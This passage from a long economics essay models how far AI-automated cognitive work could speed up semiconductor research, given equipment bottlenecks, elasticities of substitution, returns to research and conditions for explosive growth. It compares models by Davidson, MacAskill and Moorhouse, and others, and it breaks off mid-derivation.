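where x is the amount of AI work on each automated task relative to the human work it replaced, and the task elasticity is again 1/(1 − τ).

Automation raises total cognitive work substantially more when researchers move from the automated tasks to the remaining ones. When the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5 and automation increases the work done on half of them a hundredfold, total cognitive work roughly doubles if researchers stay where they were, but rises to 3.9 times its original level if they move. The larger figure assumes that researchers are interchangeable, which is unlikely to hold in the chip industry. An engineer who has spent ten years on circuit layout can't take over the development of an etching process within a month.

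When the task elasticity is below 1, the tasks that AI has taken over also become less important as their output grows, and the remaining tasks become more important. Davidson compares this to health care and education growing as a share of the economy while agriculture shrank. He adds that the rising weight of the remaining tasks can stand in for new tasks that AI cannot do at first.

The outer function joins the cognitive work to equipment:

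F/F₀ = (0.3(K/K₀)^ρ + 0.7(C/C₀)^ρ)^(1/ρ)

When ρ is negative, a shortage of equipment limits what extra thinking can achieve. Davidson expects some shortage in hardware research because engineers sometimes have to run experiments to learn how materials and new chip designs behave. For goods production, he gives the example of building a house, which takes physical inputs that no amount of thinking can replace.

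Davidson estimates that, with capital and technology fixed, unlimited cognitive labour would raise GDP only about fourfold. If capital's share is one half, that ceiling implies a ρ of about −0.5, or an elasticity of about 0.67. His values make capital a much tighter bottleneck for GDP than for research. Part of that difference would exist even if the elasticities were equal, because capital has a smaller share in research. At an elasticity of 0.67, a 30% capital share would put the ceiling at about 11 times the original research input instead of four.

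### Duplicated work changes the elasticity

Anyone who takes a value of ρ from the Full Takeoff Model needs to know how Davidson allows for duplicated effort. In the idea production function introduced earlier, equipment and cognitive work first combine into F, and the exponent λ then applies to the total. In his appendix on hardware research, Davidson applies λ to each input separately and combines them afterwards. The effective research input is then

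(0.3K^(λρ) + 0.7C^(λρ))^(1/ρ)

This is the same as an ordinary CES function with the exponent λρ, raised to the power λ. The elasticity between equipment and cognitive work is therefore 1/(1 − λρ), not the usual 1/(1 − ρ). Davidson's rough best guess for λ is two thirds. At a ρ of −0.5, that gives an elasticity of 0.75, while the usual conversion gives 0.67. When the two inputs are complements, the usual conversion therefore makes equipment look like more of a bottleneck than it is in the model.

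Davidson adds up effective research input over time to get a running total, R. Chip performance per dollar is proportional to R^r, so each doubling of R doubles it r times. This is the earlier idea production function in another form. The returns to research defined there equal λ times Davidson's r, or simply r in his main text, where he sets λ to 1.

Historical data on research and chip performance determine only the product of λ and r, so assuming a lower λ means assuming a higher r, and his long-run forecast stays the same. But with a lower λ, faster growth in research takes longer to show up in chip performance.

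Davidson's best guess is that r in hardware is currently about 5. He lowers it by a constant amount for every tenfold improvement in performance per dollar, until it reaches zero at the physical limits of computing. For example, if r started at 2 and the limits were six tenfold improvements away, r would fall to 1 after three.

In the simplified version, equipment weakens the feedback from better chips to more research. Suppose AI does every cognitive task, equipment stays fixed, and AI labour grows in proportion to chip performance. Each year then adds an amount proportional to R^(0.7r) to the total R, so R's growth rate is proportional to R^(0.7r−1) and rises over time if 0.7r is above 1. At Davidson's best guess, 0.7r is 3.5, and growth would keep speeding up until r fell to about 1.4. With an elasticity of substitution below 1, the factor of 0.7 would shrink over time.

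Even then, better designs would take time to matter, because they improve only new chips. Davidson calculates the world's computing power each year as last year's stock plus new production. If existing chips vastly outnumber new ones, a sudden improvement in chip design does little at first to increase the number of AI workers.

### Where new equipment comes from

In the Full Takeoff Model, the stock of research equipment can grow because the economy reinvests part of its output in capital, and some of that capital goes to hardware research. Plentiful cognitive work raises output a lot at first, so investment rises too. After a while, capital limits output, so further cognitive work adds little and investment levels off. Capital growth eventually accelerates as general productivity rises.

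That last stage takes many decades because AI has no effect on general productivity in the model. Davidson considers this unrealistically slow. He expects that, long before the model's capital stock starts doubling annually, billions of AI systems could design robot-run factories that can collectively reproduce themselves within a year.

In hardware research, the growth of equipment can matter more than the exact elasticity of substitution, because the elasticity makes a large difference only when one input far outgrows the other. Someone who thinks cognitive work is a poor substitute for equipment could therefore still expect very fast progress in chips if AI learned to build laboratories quickly, though Davidson's model includes no way for AI to do that.

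### Chips times software

A 2026 paper by Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek, *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, describes research as an innovation network, in which progress in one field raises research in others. Its baseline model is simpler than Davidson's earlier Full Takeoff Model because the task elasticity is 1 and research uses no equipment.

AI labour is chips times software. If Q is the available computing power and S the efficiency of the software, the input to hardware research takes the form

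F = L^(1−f) × (Q × S)^f

The input to hardware research grows at (1 − f) times the growth rate of the human workforce, plus f times the sum of the growth rates of computing power and software efficiency, where f is the automation share. A 1% improvement in software efficiency therefore helps hardware research as much as 1% more computing power does. Software research has a formula of the same form, with its own researchers and automation share, so better chips also help software research and each field speeds up the other.

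Partial automation has a large effect if the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 1. If AI does half the tasks and AI labour grows a hundredfold, cognitive work rises tenfold, even though people do no more than before. At an elasticity of 0.5, the same increase would not quite double cognitive work. This difference disappears once AI does every task. Jones and Tonetti, who also model the automation of both goods and ideas, take the more pessimistic view that tasks are "weak links", or complements.

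The absence of equipment is a separate matter, and full automation does not make it go away. To include equipment at an elasticity of 1, one gives it a share α and scales down the other exponents:

F = K^α × (L^(1−f) × (Q × S)^f)^(1−α)

At a capital share of 30%, this formula is the same as the one in the simplified Full Takeoff Model. The exponent on AI labour falls from f to 0.7f, so any improvement in chips or software contributes 30% less to the growth of research.

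A formula that leaves out equipment gives it a share of zero, which goes further than assuming that thinking can easily replace it. Suppose AI does all the cognitive tasks, AI labour grows a hundredfold and equipment stays the same. Without equipment in the formula, the research input also grows a hundredfold. With equipment at a 30% share, it grows 25-fold at an elasticity of 1. Even if equipment and cognitive work are perfect substitutes, it grows only about 70-fold, because the 30% of the original input that came from equipment has not grown.

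This simplification seems reasonable for software research, at least with regard to laboratories, and Davidson made the same choice in 2023. It is harder to defend for hardware research. The formula may be close enough for circuit design, but it describes only part of the work in process development.

### The technology explosion model

MacAskill and Moorhouse use a formula for research in the whole economy. They call a large and sustained rise in the rate of technological progress a technology explosion, and in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* they ask how much AI labour it would take to produce one. The growth rate of technology is

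g_A = constant × (C^0.7 × P^0.3)^0.75 / A^2.4

The part in brackets is their Cobb-Douglas formula from earlier, where P covers physical labour as well as capital. The formula has no inner function for individual tasks because it applies to a time when AI can do almost all the cognitive work in research.

The exponents 0.75 and 2.4 are the λ and β of the idea production function. MacAskill and Moorhouse take them from a study by Bloom and colleagues of research productivity from 1930 to 2015. In that study, β is 3.1 if nobody duplicates anyone else's work (λ = 1), and 2.4 if λ is 0.75. The returns to research, λ/β, are about 0.32 in the first case and 0.31 in the second, so here too the historical record mostly determines the ratio and provides little information about λ and β separately.

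A value of 0.31 is about a sixteenth of Davidson's estimate for hardware. The economy as a whole has needed enormous increases in research effort to keep technology growing steadily, whereas chips have improved much faster than chip research has grown. With returns as low as 0.31, general technological progress could not sustain an acceleration just by funding more AI researchers, so MacAskill and Moorhouse rely on progress in AI itself to keep AI labour growing rapidly.

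When research input grows steadily, technology grows at the rate

g_A = 0.75 × (0.7g_C + 0.3g_P) / 2.4

On the normal path, research effort grows by 4% a year and technology by 1.25%. For technology to keep growing ten times as fast, research effort would have to grow by 40% a year. If P stayed fixed, cognitive work alone would have to grow by 57% a year, and it would also need the larger initial jump described earlier, about 80-fold.

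MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that a century of progress in a decade would require roughly 620 times as much research effort if thinking were the only input. Repeating their calculation with P fixed gives about 7,400 times as much cognitive work, about twelve times the first figure. In the main text they allow for physical bottlenecks by multiplying their requirement by ten, from a rounded 1,000 to 10,000, which is close to the factor of twelve that their formula implies.

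These figures could be too high, because the duplication exponent λ may be set too low. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite Ekerdt and Wu, who argue that about half of what looks like duplicated effort is a decline in researchers' average ability as the profession grows. Additional AI researchers would not be less able than the first ones, so for them λ could be closer to 1. If λ were 1, the initial jump in cognitive work needed for tenfold progress would be 27-fold instead of 80-fold.

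A lower elasticity would matter far more. Suppose it were 0.5, with the same 70% and 30% shares at the start. If physical labour and capital stayed fixed, unlimited cognitive work could raise the research input only by a factor of 3.3, and the rate of progress by a factor of about 2.5. An immediate tenfold increase in the rate of progress would therefore require at least 6.5 times as much physical labour and capital. A tenfold allowance of extra cognitive work covers the bottlenecks at an elasticity of 1, but no amount would be enough at 0.5.

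MacAskill and Moorhouse answer that P would not stay fixed. If equipment held research back, there would be strong incentives to build more of it. AI systems could direct people to run more experiments in parallel, and robots could later take over that work. They seem right about the direction, but their formula doesn't include how fast this would happen.

Another of their arguments works for technology as a whole but not for chips. They point out that overall progress is an average, so rapid advances in mathematics, computer science and simulation could make up for slow ones in fields that depend on experiments. For a chip company, a better circuit design may partly compensate for a delayed manufacturing process, but progress in mathematics does not make up for a fully booked pilot line.

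### Physical action and information

Growiec, Jabłońska and Parteka divide the inputs differently in their hardware-software framework. In their terms, "hardware" means everything that performs physical actions and "software" means everything that processes information, including human minds. One can write the structure as

Y = F(G₁(human physical work, machines), G₂(human thinking, AI))

where Y is output, G₁ combines the sources of physical action and G₂ the sources of information processing. The elasticity is above 1 inside each group and below 1 between the two. A robot can replace a technician who moves wafers, and an AI system can replace an engineer who analyses the measurements, but a better analysis does not move the wafers.

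This grouping fits a chip laboratory better than a division into capital and labour because it puts a technician's work with the tools rather than with the engineer's calculations. Davidson's suggestion to count manual tasks as part of capital's share gives almost the same grouping, but Growiec and colleagues also let machines replace people in physical work, whereas Davidson includes only the automation of cognitive work. He says a better model would have a second process in which robots take over physical labour.

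High substitutability within the information group makes equipment the main constraint sooner. In the earlier case, where AI does half the cognitive tasks and AI labour on each increases a hundredfold, total cognitive work barely doubles at a task elasticity of 0.5 but rises 30-fold at an elasticity of 2. With equipment fixed at half of research spending, that 30-fold rise lifts the research input to 1.9 times its original level at an equipment elasticity of 0.5, and to 10.6 times at an elasticity of 2.

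The equipment elasticity can therefore be ignored until automation is nearly complete only if tasks are complements. If Growiec and colleagues are right about how well AI can substitute for people, a shortage of equipment could hold back research while people still do half of the tasks. This would confuse people inside a company, because AI would be doing more and more of the work, with few signs of a human bottleneck, yet chips would not be improving much faster.

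Applying the framework to hardware research requires moving the chips that run AI workers from the physical group to the information group, so that the elasticity between the two groups can serve as an equipment elasticity.

### The models side by side

The four models make these choices about research:

| Model | Inputs | Equipment share | Equipment elasticity | Task elasticity | Can equipment accumulate? |
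|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Takeoff Model, hardware research | Equipment, human labour, AI labour | 30% | Below 1 (1 in the simplified version) | Below 1 (1 in the simplified version) | Yes, from reinvested output |
| Innovation-network model, baseline | Human labour, AI labour | None | Does not apply | 1 | Does not apply |
| Technology explosion model, whole economy | Cognitive work; physical labour and capital together | 30%, including physical labour | 1 | Does not apply (one total for cognitive work) | Fixed in the main calculation, though its authors expect growth |
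| Hardware-software framework, whole economy | Physical action and information, each from people and machines | Varies with the mix of inputs | Below 1, between physical action and information | Above 1, between people and AI | Yes |

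## How much faster could hardware research go if only cognitive work became abundant?

If equipment accounts for 30% of research spending and the equipment elasticity is 0.5, unlimited cognitive work can raise the research input to at most 3.3 times its present level. At an elasticity of 0.8, the limit is about 120 times. Estimating how much such increases would improve chips adds further uncertainty, and the estimates become less trustworthy as the increases get larger.

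### The ceiling with fixed equipment

In the normalised CES function, s is equipment's share of research spending at the baseline. If equipment stays at its baseline level, K/K₀ equals 1 and the function becomes

F/F₀ = (s + (1 − s)(C/C₀)^ρ)^(1/ρ)

When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so (C/C₀)^ρ shrinks towards zero as cognitive work grows. Eventually only s is left inside the brackets, and the research input approaches

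maximum F/F₀ = s^(1/ρ) = (1/s)^(σ/(1−σ))

At an elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1 and the ceiling is 1/s. Computer scientists know this case as Amdahl's law, which describes how much faster a program runs when only part of it speeds up. If 30% of the original running time can't be reduced, the program can run at most about 3.3 times as fast, however fast the rest becomes.

The table gives the ceiling for three equipment shares. The elasticities span the 0.45 to 0.87 range cited earlier for capital and labour in the US economy. That range may not apply to chip laboratories.

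| σ | Ceiling if s = 10% | Ceiling if s = 30% | Ceiling if s = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 6.6 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 3.3 | 2 |
| 0.67 | 100 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 10,000 | 120 | 16 |
| 0.87 | 4.9 million | 3,200 | 103 |
| 1 | None | None | None |

A 10% share is close to what American chip manufacturers clearly spend on research equipment, and 30% is Davidson's figure. A 50% share might suit a toolmaker, if one counts the work of its many technicians with the equipment. The share matters so much that two people can disagree about both it and the elasticity yet arrive at similar ceilings. A 10% share and an elasticity of 0.5 give a ceiling of 10, while a 30% share and an elasticity of 0.67 give 11.

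The ceiling also becomes extremely sensitive to errors in the elasticity as the elasticity approaches 1. With a 30% share, an elasticity estimate of 0.5, plus or minus 0.1, puts the ceiling between 2.2 and 6.1. The same margin around 0.8 puts it between 17 and about 51,000.

If the elasticity of substitution is exactly 1, the function becomes F/F₀ = (C/C₀)^(1−s), so research input keeps rising as long as cognitive work does. With a capital share of 30%, a tenfold increase in research input requires 27 times as much cognitive work, and a hundredfold increase requires about 720 times as much.

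### How much cognitive work it takes to get near the ceiling

A ceiling matters only if AI labour can grow enough to approach it. Setting F/F₀ to half of the ceiling and solving for cognitive work gives

C/C₀ = [(1 − s)/(s(2^(−ρ) − 1))]^(−1/ρ)

With a 30% equipment share, the results are as follows. The last column shows what a thousandfold increase in cognitive work would achieve.

| σ | Half of the ceiling | Cognitive work needed to reach it | Research input with 1,000 times the cognitive work |
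|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 1.3 | 1.6 times | 2.7 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 2.3 times | 3.3 |
| 0.67 | 5.6 | 32 times | 9.6 |
| 0.8 | 62 | 23,000 times | 31 |
| 0.87 | 1,600 | 800 million times | 55 |
| 1 | No ceiling | No ceiling | 126 |

At low elasticities, most of the gain comes from the early increases in cognitive work. A company with an elasticity of 0.5 would get halfway to its ceiling by slightly more than doubling its cognitive work, and within 10% of the ceiling with 21 times as much. After that, more AI engineers would add almost nothing until more equipment arrived.

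At an elasticity of 0.87 the ceiling has almost no practical meaning, because no company will have 800 million times its present cognitive work any time soon. The slow rise towards the ceiling is what limits research. For the same reason, whether the elasticity is above or below 1 matters a great deal if cognitive work grows without limit, but much less for any increase in AI labour that a company might actually see. A thousandfold increase in cognitive work gives a research input of 96 at an elasticity of 0.95, 126 at 1 and 158 at 1.05, although only the first case has a ceiling.

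### The research behind Moore's law

How much chip progress a given research input produces depends on the returns to research, r. Davidson and Forethought both start from a value of about 5 for hardware. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) implies the same value in its study of Moore's law, the regularity that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.

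They collected the research budgets of 30 semiconductor companies and 11 makers of semiconductor equipment from around the world, covering 1971 to 2014. For conglomerates such as IBM and Samsung, they used patents to estimate how much of the research was on semiconductors. They divided the total by the average income of American men with at least a bachelor's degree, and called the result the effective number of researchers. The OECD explains that this is the number of scientists the companies could have employed if they had spent the whole budget on hiring. Some of the money went on equipment and materials, so the figure isn't a headcount.

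By this measure, research effort rose 18-fold, or about 6.8% a year. Transistor counts grew at a steady 35% a year (continuously compounded), so the percentage gain per unit of effort fell to an eighteenth of its initial level. With λ = 1, the condition for steady growth gives β = 7/35 = 0.2 and r = 1/β = 5, which means the number of transistors on a chip doubled about five times for each doubling of research effort.

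Diminishing returns are much milder for chips than for the economy as a whole. According to Bloom and colleagues, the productivity of chip research fell so far mainly because companies expanded their research so quickly.

The value of 5 depends on whose research is counted. Bloom and colleagues tried several versions for the whole industry, in which effort rose between 8-fold and 26-fold. Dividing the 35% by the corresponding growth rates of effort gives returns from 7.3 down to 4.6. When they counted only Intel, effort rose 347-fold, which would mean returns of 2.6. But Intel was a small start-up in 1971, with 0.4% of the industry's research spending, so that version mostly reflects Intel's own growth.

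### Objections to the estimate

Guzey, Rischel and colleagues (2021) object in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* that the conclusion follows from how Bloom and colleagues define an idea. They define it as something that raises the transistor count by a fixed percentage. If an idea instead added a fixed number of transistors, research productivity would have risen about 64,000-fold over the same period.

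This is a good objection to the study's title, but it doesn't change the returns to research, because r compares the growth of two measured quantities and doesn't depend on how an idea is defined. Both descriptions fit the same curve because, with β = 0.2, the percentage gain per unit of research falls as A^−0.2, while the number of transistors added per unit of research rises as A^0.8.

Guzey and colleagues also show how four adjustments, multiplied together, could turn the 18-fold rise into a halving. They first count only semiconductor research, which lowers the rise to 8-fold, as in one version Bloom and colleagues report. They halve this to allow for research on other uses of semiconductors, such as solar cells and sensors. Next they suppose that the typical chip researcher has fallen from the 99.75th to the 99.25th percentile of ability and so has a quarter as many ideas. Finally, they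 suppose that ageing, bureaucratic companies make it twice as hard to get an idea into production.

They call the exercise hypothetical, and say they find it implausible that the number of researchers needed for each doubling stayed constant. Bloom and colleagues made much the same point in reply, saying that their finding would be wrong only if the effective number of researchers of constant quality working on Moore's law had been the same in 1975 and 2005. The direction of the error matters for forecasts of AI-driven progress. If true research effort grew less than measured effort, the returns were higher than 5. Applying only the first two adjustments, which leaves a fourfold rise in effort, gives returns of about 11.

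The blog Nintil examined the same data and found that Intel dominates the spending. It also questioned the choice of companies, since firms such as Broadcom and Analog Devices contributed little to the record transistor counts. Nintil counted only the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and the toolmakers, which leaves out chip design. Their research spending still rose about eightfold relative to wages, which Nintil took to confirm the lowest of the industry-wide estimates.

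The agreement is weaker than it looks, because Nintil's eightfold rise took 20 years (1995 to 2015) and the other took 43. Nintil's rise is growth of about 10.5% a year, which implies returns of about 3.3 instead of 7.3 if transistor counts kept doubling every two years. The lower number deserves some weight here because manufacturing and toolmaking depend more on equipment than any other part of the industry.

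Transistor counts also differ from computing performance per dollar, which is what hardware research is supposed to raise. Nintil notes that most other measures of chip progress have slowed more than the transistor count, but the effect on r seems modest. If performance per dollar rose 37% a year (31% continuously compounded) while research effort grew 6.8%, r would be about 4.6.

### One year of research at the ceiling

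Suppose the research input jumps to M times its present level and stays there for a year. With λ = 1, the idea production function implies that A^β rises by the same amount in every period of constant research. If chips are improving at a rate of 37% a year when the jump happens, then after one year their performance per dollar is H times what it was, where

H = (1 + 0.2 × 0.37 × M)^5

This arithmetic is illustrative, not a forecast. It assumes that cognitive work becomes unlimited overnight, that companies can use it immediately, and that better designs reach the market without delay. The 37% is plausible for AI chips. Epoch AI, a research institute, calculates that NVIDIA's GB300 chip delivers about 37 times as much performance per dollar as the company's P100 did in 2016. That is growth of about 40% a year, continuously compounded.

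With no increase in research (M = 1), chips become 1.4 times as good in a year. At M = 2.7, the ceiling for an elasticity of 0.45 and a 30% equipment share, they become 2.5 times as good in a year. At M = 11, the ceiling for an elasticity of 0.67, they become about 20 times as good. At a steady 37% a year, continuously compounded, the 2.5-fold gain would take about two and a half years and the 20-fold gain about eight years.

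The formula treats 37% as the growth rate at the moment of the jump. If 37% is instead the gain over a whole year, the rate at the start is closer to 31%, and the three results fall to 1.36, 2.2 and 14.

Disagreement over r makes little difference to the gain in the first year. Replacing r = 5 with any value from 2.6 to 7.3 gives a gain of 2.3 to 2.5 times at M = 2.7, and 12 to 26 times at M = 11. The value of r matters far more later, because a permanent increase in research input eventually makes chips M^r times as good as they would otherwise have been. At M = 2.7, they would be about 13 times as good if r is 2.6, and about 1,300 times as good if r is 7.3.

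The acceleration also fades. At the ceiling, better chips can run more AI workers, but the extra workers add nothing, so research input stops rising while ideas keep getting harder to find. With M = 2.7, progress would slow to its original 37% a year after about eight and a half years. By then, chips would be nearly 140 times as good as at the start, compared with about 23 times if they had improved at the original rate throughout.

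### Duplicated work

At an elasticity of 0.8, the formula gives an improvement of about 107,000 times in one year, and at 0.87, 700 billion times. These numbers are absurd, and the most obvious reason is the assumption that doubling research in a given year doubles progress.

A λ below 1 would allow for duplicated work, but Bloom and colleagues set it to 1 for three reasons. They measure research by spending, which already gives less weight to less talented, lower-paid researchers. A lower λ would reduce the fall in research productivity but not eliminate it. Economists also disagree on the right value, and some consider values above 1 because researchers can help one another.

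Bloom and colleagues also expect λ to be lower in the short run than in the long run. Doubling research within a year would cause a lot of duplicated work, while a gradual expansion gives people time to find different things to do. This justifies using the long-run value in a study covering 43 years, but the short-run value is the relevant one for a large, sudden increase in AI labour, and there is little historical evidence on it. When they lower λ to 0.75, research productivity falls by 5.1% a year instead of 6.8%, so β drops to about 0.15 and λ/β stays at about 5.

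With duplication included and r kept at 5, the one-year formula becomes

H = (1 + 0.2λ × 0.37 × M^λ)^(5/λ)

The table shows the improvement in performance per dollar after one year at the ceiling, again with a 30% equipment share.

| σ | M | λ = 1 | λ = 0.75 | λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 2.7 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | 3.3 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| 0.67 | 11 | 20 | 7.0 | 3.2 |
| 0.8 | 120 | 107,000 | 1,700 | 31 |
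| 0.87 | 3,200 | 700 billion | 1.8 billion | 77,000 |

Duplication changes the answer modestly when the elasticity is low, but by orders of magnitude when it is high. Someone who is optimistic about substitution but pessimistic about parallel work could therefore reach a similar estimate to someone with the opposite views. For example, an elasticity of 0.8 with λ = 0.5 gives a speedup of 31 times, not far from the 20 times that an elasticity of 0.67 gives with no duplication.

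It's hard to say which value suits AI. Copies of the same system might be especially likely to have the same ideas, but they could also share every result immediately and divide up the work better than thousands of engineers at rival companies, who keep secrets from each other.

### Wafer runs and physical limits

Even a 20-fold improvement in a year looks doubtful given how long it takes to make a chip. A team can complete about four full factory runs in a row in that time, and each would have to double performance per dollar. At the ordinary pace, a doubling takes a little under two years, or seven to eight runs. The comparison is rough because improvements in architecture need no new manufacturing process and short loops give some answers within days. But new designs still have to go through the factory before anyone can use them.

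Physical limits rule out the largest values. An improvement of 700 billion times would take almost twelve tenfold gains in a row, but some parts of a modern transistor are already only a few nanometres thick, or some tens of atoms. Chips can improve in ways other than shrinking, but they would still need electricity, and a dollar would still buy a limited amount of it. The very high ceilings are therefore best read as a sign that something other than equipment would stop progress first.

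### What the historical returns already include

The research budgets that Bloom and colleagues added up paid for laboratories as well as salaries, so a value of 5 is the return to expanding people and equipment together. It is consistent with M, which measures the combined research input after allowing for the shortage of equipment. Forethought's lower value of about 3 applies to cognitive work alone, so combining it with M would count the shortage twice.

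Dividing equipment spending by wages is still a crude way to measure how much equipment companies had. If equipment made up 30% of the budget and its price fell by 2% a year relative to wages, research input grew about 0.6 percentage points a year faster than measured, and the returns were about 4.7 rather than 5. If equipment prices rose faster than wages, the returns were higher than 5.

A more serious problem is that the estimate includes some progress that came from production experience rather than research. Chipmakers learn a lot about yield on their production lines, and those lines multiplied between 1971 and 2014. If this experience contributed a fifth of the progress, for example, the returns to research itself would be about 4. Even a perfect measurement of the past would describe a different situation from the one in these calculations, because companies in that period never kept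 the same laboratories for years while their cognitive work grew a hundredfold.

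## Does low substitutability prevent explosive growth or only delay it?

When two inputs are poor substitutes, growth depends on the scarce one, so low substitutability prevents explosive growth only if the scarce input can't grow along with everything else. An economy can use part of its output to build more lithography tools and pilot lines, but it can't produce more human engineers that way, at least not quickly. Low substitutability can therefore prevent explosive growth if engineers are scarce, but may only delay it if equipment is.

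Explosive growth here means growth that accelerates so fast that the modeled quantity becomes infinite in finite time, which economists also call a singularity. No real quantity can become infinite, so in practice growth would accelerate steeply until it reached some physical limit.

The human population also grew faster as it got larger, though the effect was milder. By Forethought's figures, it took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million but only 40 years to double from 3.2 billion. More people grew more food and had more ideas about how to grow it, so the land could feed still more people. Davidson (2021) argues in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* that economic growth accelerated over the past 10,000 years because labour, capital and technology could all accumulate. Then people in richer countries began to have fewer children, and income per person in the leading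 economies has grown at a steady rate for about 150 years.

*Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) gives three reasons to think that AI could speed up economic growth about tenfold. One is that AI labour could restart the old process, because companies can buy more of it with the output it helps to produce. The paper also considers nine counterarguments, including that production could run into bottlenecks.

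### The explosion condition

In their 2026 model of research sectors that speed one another up, Davidson and colleagues find that growth becomes explosive if

f_Y + f_S × r_S + f_H × r_H + f_A × r_A/(1 − α) > 1

Each f is the automation share in one part of the economy: goods and services (Y), software research (S), hardware research (H) and the research that raises general productivity (A). Each r is the returns to research in that field, and α is capital's share of income in the production of goods. The four terms give the eventual effects of a 1% rise in AI labour.

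- **f_Y:** Output rises by (1 − α) × f_Y per cent at first. Companies reinvest some of it in capital, which raises output again, and the total gain comes to f_Y per cent. The extra output pays for more chips.
- **f_S × r_S:** The input to software research rises by f_S per cent, which makes software f_S × r_S per cent more efficient.
- **f_H × r_H:** In the same way, a dollar buys f_H × r_H per cent more computing performance.
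- **f_A × r_A/(1 − α):** General productivity rises by f_A × r_A per cent. Reinvestment magnifies the effect on output, which again pays for more chips.

More spending on chips, better chips and better software each raise AI labour in proportion, so the sum of their percentage increases is the further rise in AI labour caused by the original 1%. If the sum is 0.5, the following rounds add 0.5%, 0.25% and so on, and the total gain, including the original 1%, is 2%. If the sum is above 1, each round is bigger than the last.

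Davidson and colleagues use returns of about 5 for hardware, so automating 20% of hardware research alone reaches the threshold (0.2 × 5 = 1). The required share falls to 17% if AI automates software research to the same extent, and to 13% if it automates every sector equally. These figures imply returns of roughly 1 for software. With returns of about 0.3 for general productivity and a labour share of about 60%, the four terms have weights of roughly 1, 1, 5 and 0.5.

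Hardware research thus supplies about two thirds of the total. A task automated there counts five times as much as one automated in goods production. (In a column about the paper, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, say about ten times, which doesn't match returns of 5.)

Growth speeds up well before the threshold. According to the column, automating 8% of tasks everywhere would already double the economy's long-run growth rate. But an economy only just above the threshold could take many decades to reach the singularity. In the paper's simulations, reaching it takes about 16 years if AI automates 15% of tasks in every sector, about 9 years at 20%, and less than six years if AI automates all of software research and 5% of tasks elsewhere. Fully automating software research alone would bring the sum to about 1, and the 5% elsewhere adds another third.

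These are surprisingly low numbers, and they depend on the baseline model's task elasticity of 1 and its lack of research equipment.

### When people are the scarce input

Davidson and colleagues call the effect of human bottlenecks "endogenous dampening". As AI labour becomes plentiful, each further 1% increase adds less, so the weights in the explosion condition shrink just when AI labour is growing fastest.

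To see how large this effect is, write θ for the task elasticity, X for AI labour in hardware research and L for human labour, measured so that one unit of either does the same amount of work on a task. Suppose that AI and people each spread their work evenly over their own tasks. The percentage gain in cognitive work from 1% more AI labour, v, is then given by

v/(1 − v) = (f_H/(1 − f_H))^(1/θ) × (X/L)^((θ−1)/θ)

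When the elasticity is 1, v equals the automation share, f_H. When the elasticity is lower, v falls as AI labour per human rises, and the hardware term in the explosion condition becomes v × r_H.

Suppose θ is 0.5 and AI performs 20% of hardware research tasks, with as much labour on each task as people put into theirs. At first v is 20%, so the hardware term is 1, exactly the threshold. Then AI labour per human rises tenfold. If AI still performs the same tasks, v drops to 2.4% and the hardware term to about 0.12, so the feedback loop loses almost 90% of its strength.

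More automation can undo this. If the share of tasks automated rose to about 44% during the same tenfold increase, v would stay at 20% and the hardware term at 1. The next three tenfold increases would require shares of 71%, 89% and 96%. The ratio of automated to human tasks has to grow at (1 − θ) times the growth rate of AI labour per human. With an elasticity of 0.67, the first tenfold increase would require a share of only 35%. Without new automation, the hardware term would then fall to 0.37 instead of 0.12.

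This is why the paper claims that bottlenecks don't rule out explosive growth if automation advances fast enough. The column cites an estimate that the world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022. If AI labour in hardware research grew at that pace, with θ at 0.5 and no growth in human staff, automation would have to rise from 20% to 44% of tasks in just under two years, and to 71% in just under four. Better software would shorten these times by making AI labour grow even faster.

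The best evidence on whether automation could keep up comes from software research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* derives almost the same condition, that the share of tasks only people can do must shrink fast enough relative to the growth of research. It measures this by the length of tasks that AI systems can complete with a 50% success rate, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. It estimates that each doubling of this length automates about 60% of the remaining human work in AI research. At that rate the human share shrinks about 3.45 times as fast as an explosion requires, but the 95% interval runs from 0.60 to 8.22 times, so automation could be too slow.

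Fast automation alone wouldn't be enough. With a fixed stock of computing power, automating more tasks only spreads the same AI labour more thinly, so software also has to become more efficient. The estimate of that effect is 1.07, barely above the required 1.

The study doesn't apply the 3.45 to chips, and I wouldn't either. Most of the work in AI research is recorded as code and text, which AI systems can learn from. Process engineers at chip manufacturers rely on unpublished measurements and on experience with particular machines, so the last 10% or 20% of their tasks could take much longer to automate. While those tasks remained, growth could accelerate as slowly as it does in Jones and Tonetti's model. But the obstacle would disappear once AI could do them, so scarce human labour delays an explosion but doesn't rule it out.

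### When equipment is the scarce input

Automation doesn't help in the same way if laboratories are scarce. Once AI performs every cognitive task, it has no more human tasks to take over, but hardware research still requires running wafers through machines.

If the equipment elasticity is 1, the need for equipment changes the threshold less than one might expect. Suppose equipment accounts for 30% of the input to hardware research. If AI automates only hardware research, the threshold rises from 20% to about 29%, because AI labour affects only the other 70% of the input. But if AI automates every sector equally, the threshold falls slightly, from 13% to about 12%, because higher output pays for more equipment, which strengthens the feedback loop.

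Wear on equipment doesn't change the threshold for explosive growth either. *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth* (Chad Jones, 2026) includes a proof by ChatGPT 5.2 Pro for a similar model, in which capital produces ideas and ideas produce capital. Growth explodes if a gain is larger after one pass through this loop. Wear rises only in proportion to the capital stock, while the feedback rises faster and eventually outweighs it.

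The result is different when the elasticity is below 1. The following derivation extends these models and is not a result from the papers. It assumes that AI performs all the cognitive tasks, equipment is fixed and has a 30% share at the start, and AI labour grows only because chips improve. It also assumes returns of 5, no duplicated work and an initial growth rate of 37% a year in chip performance per dollar.

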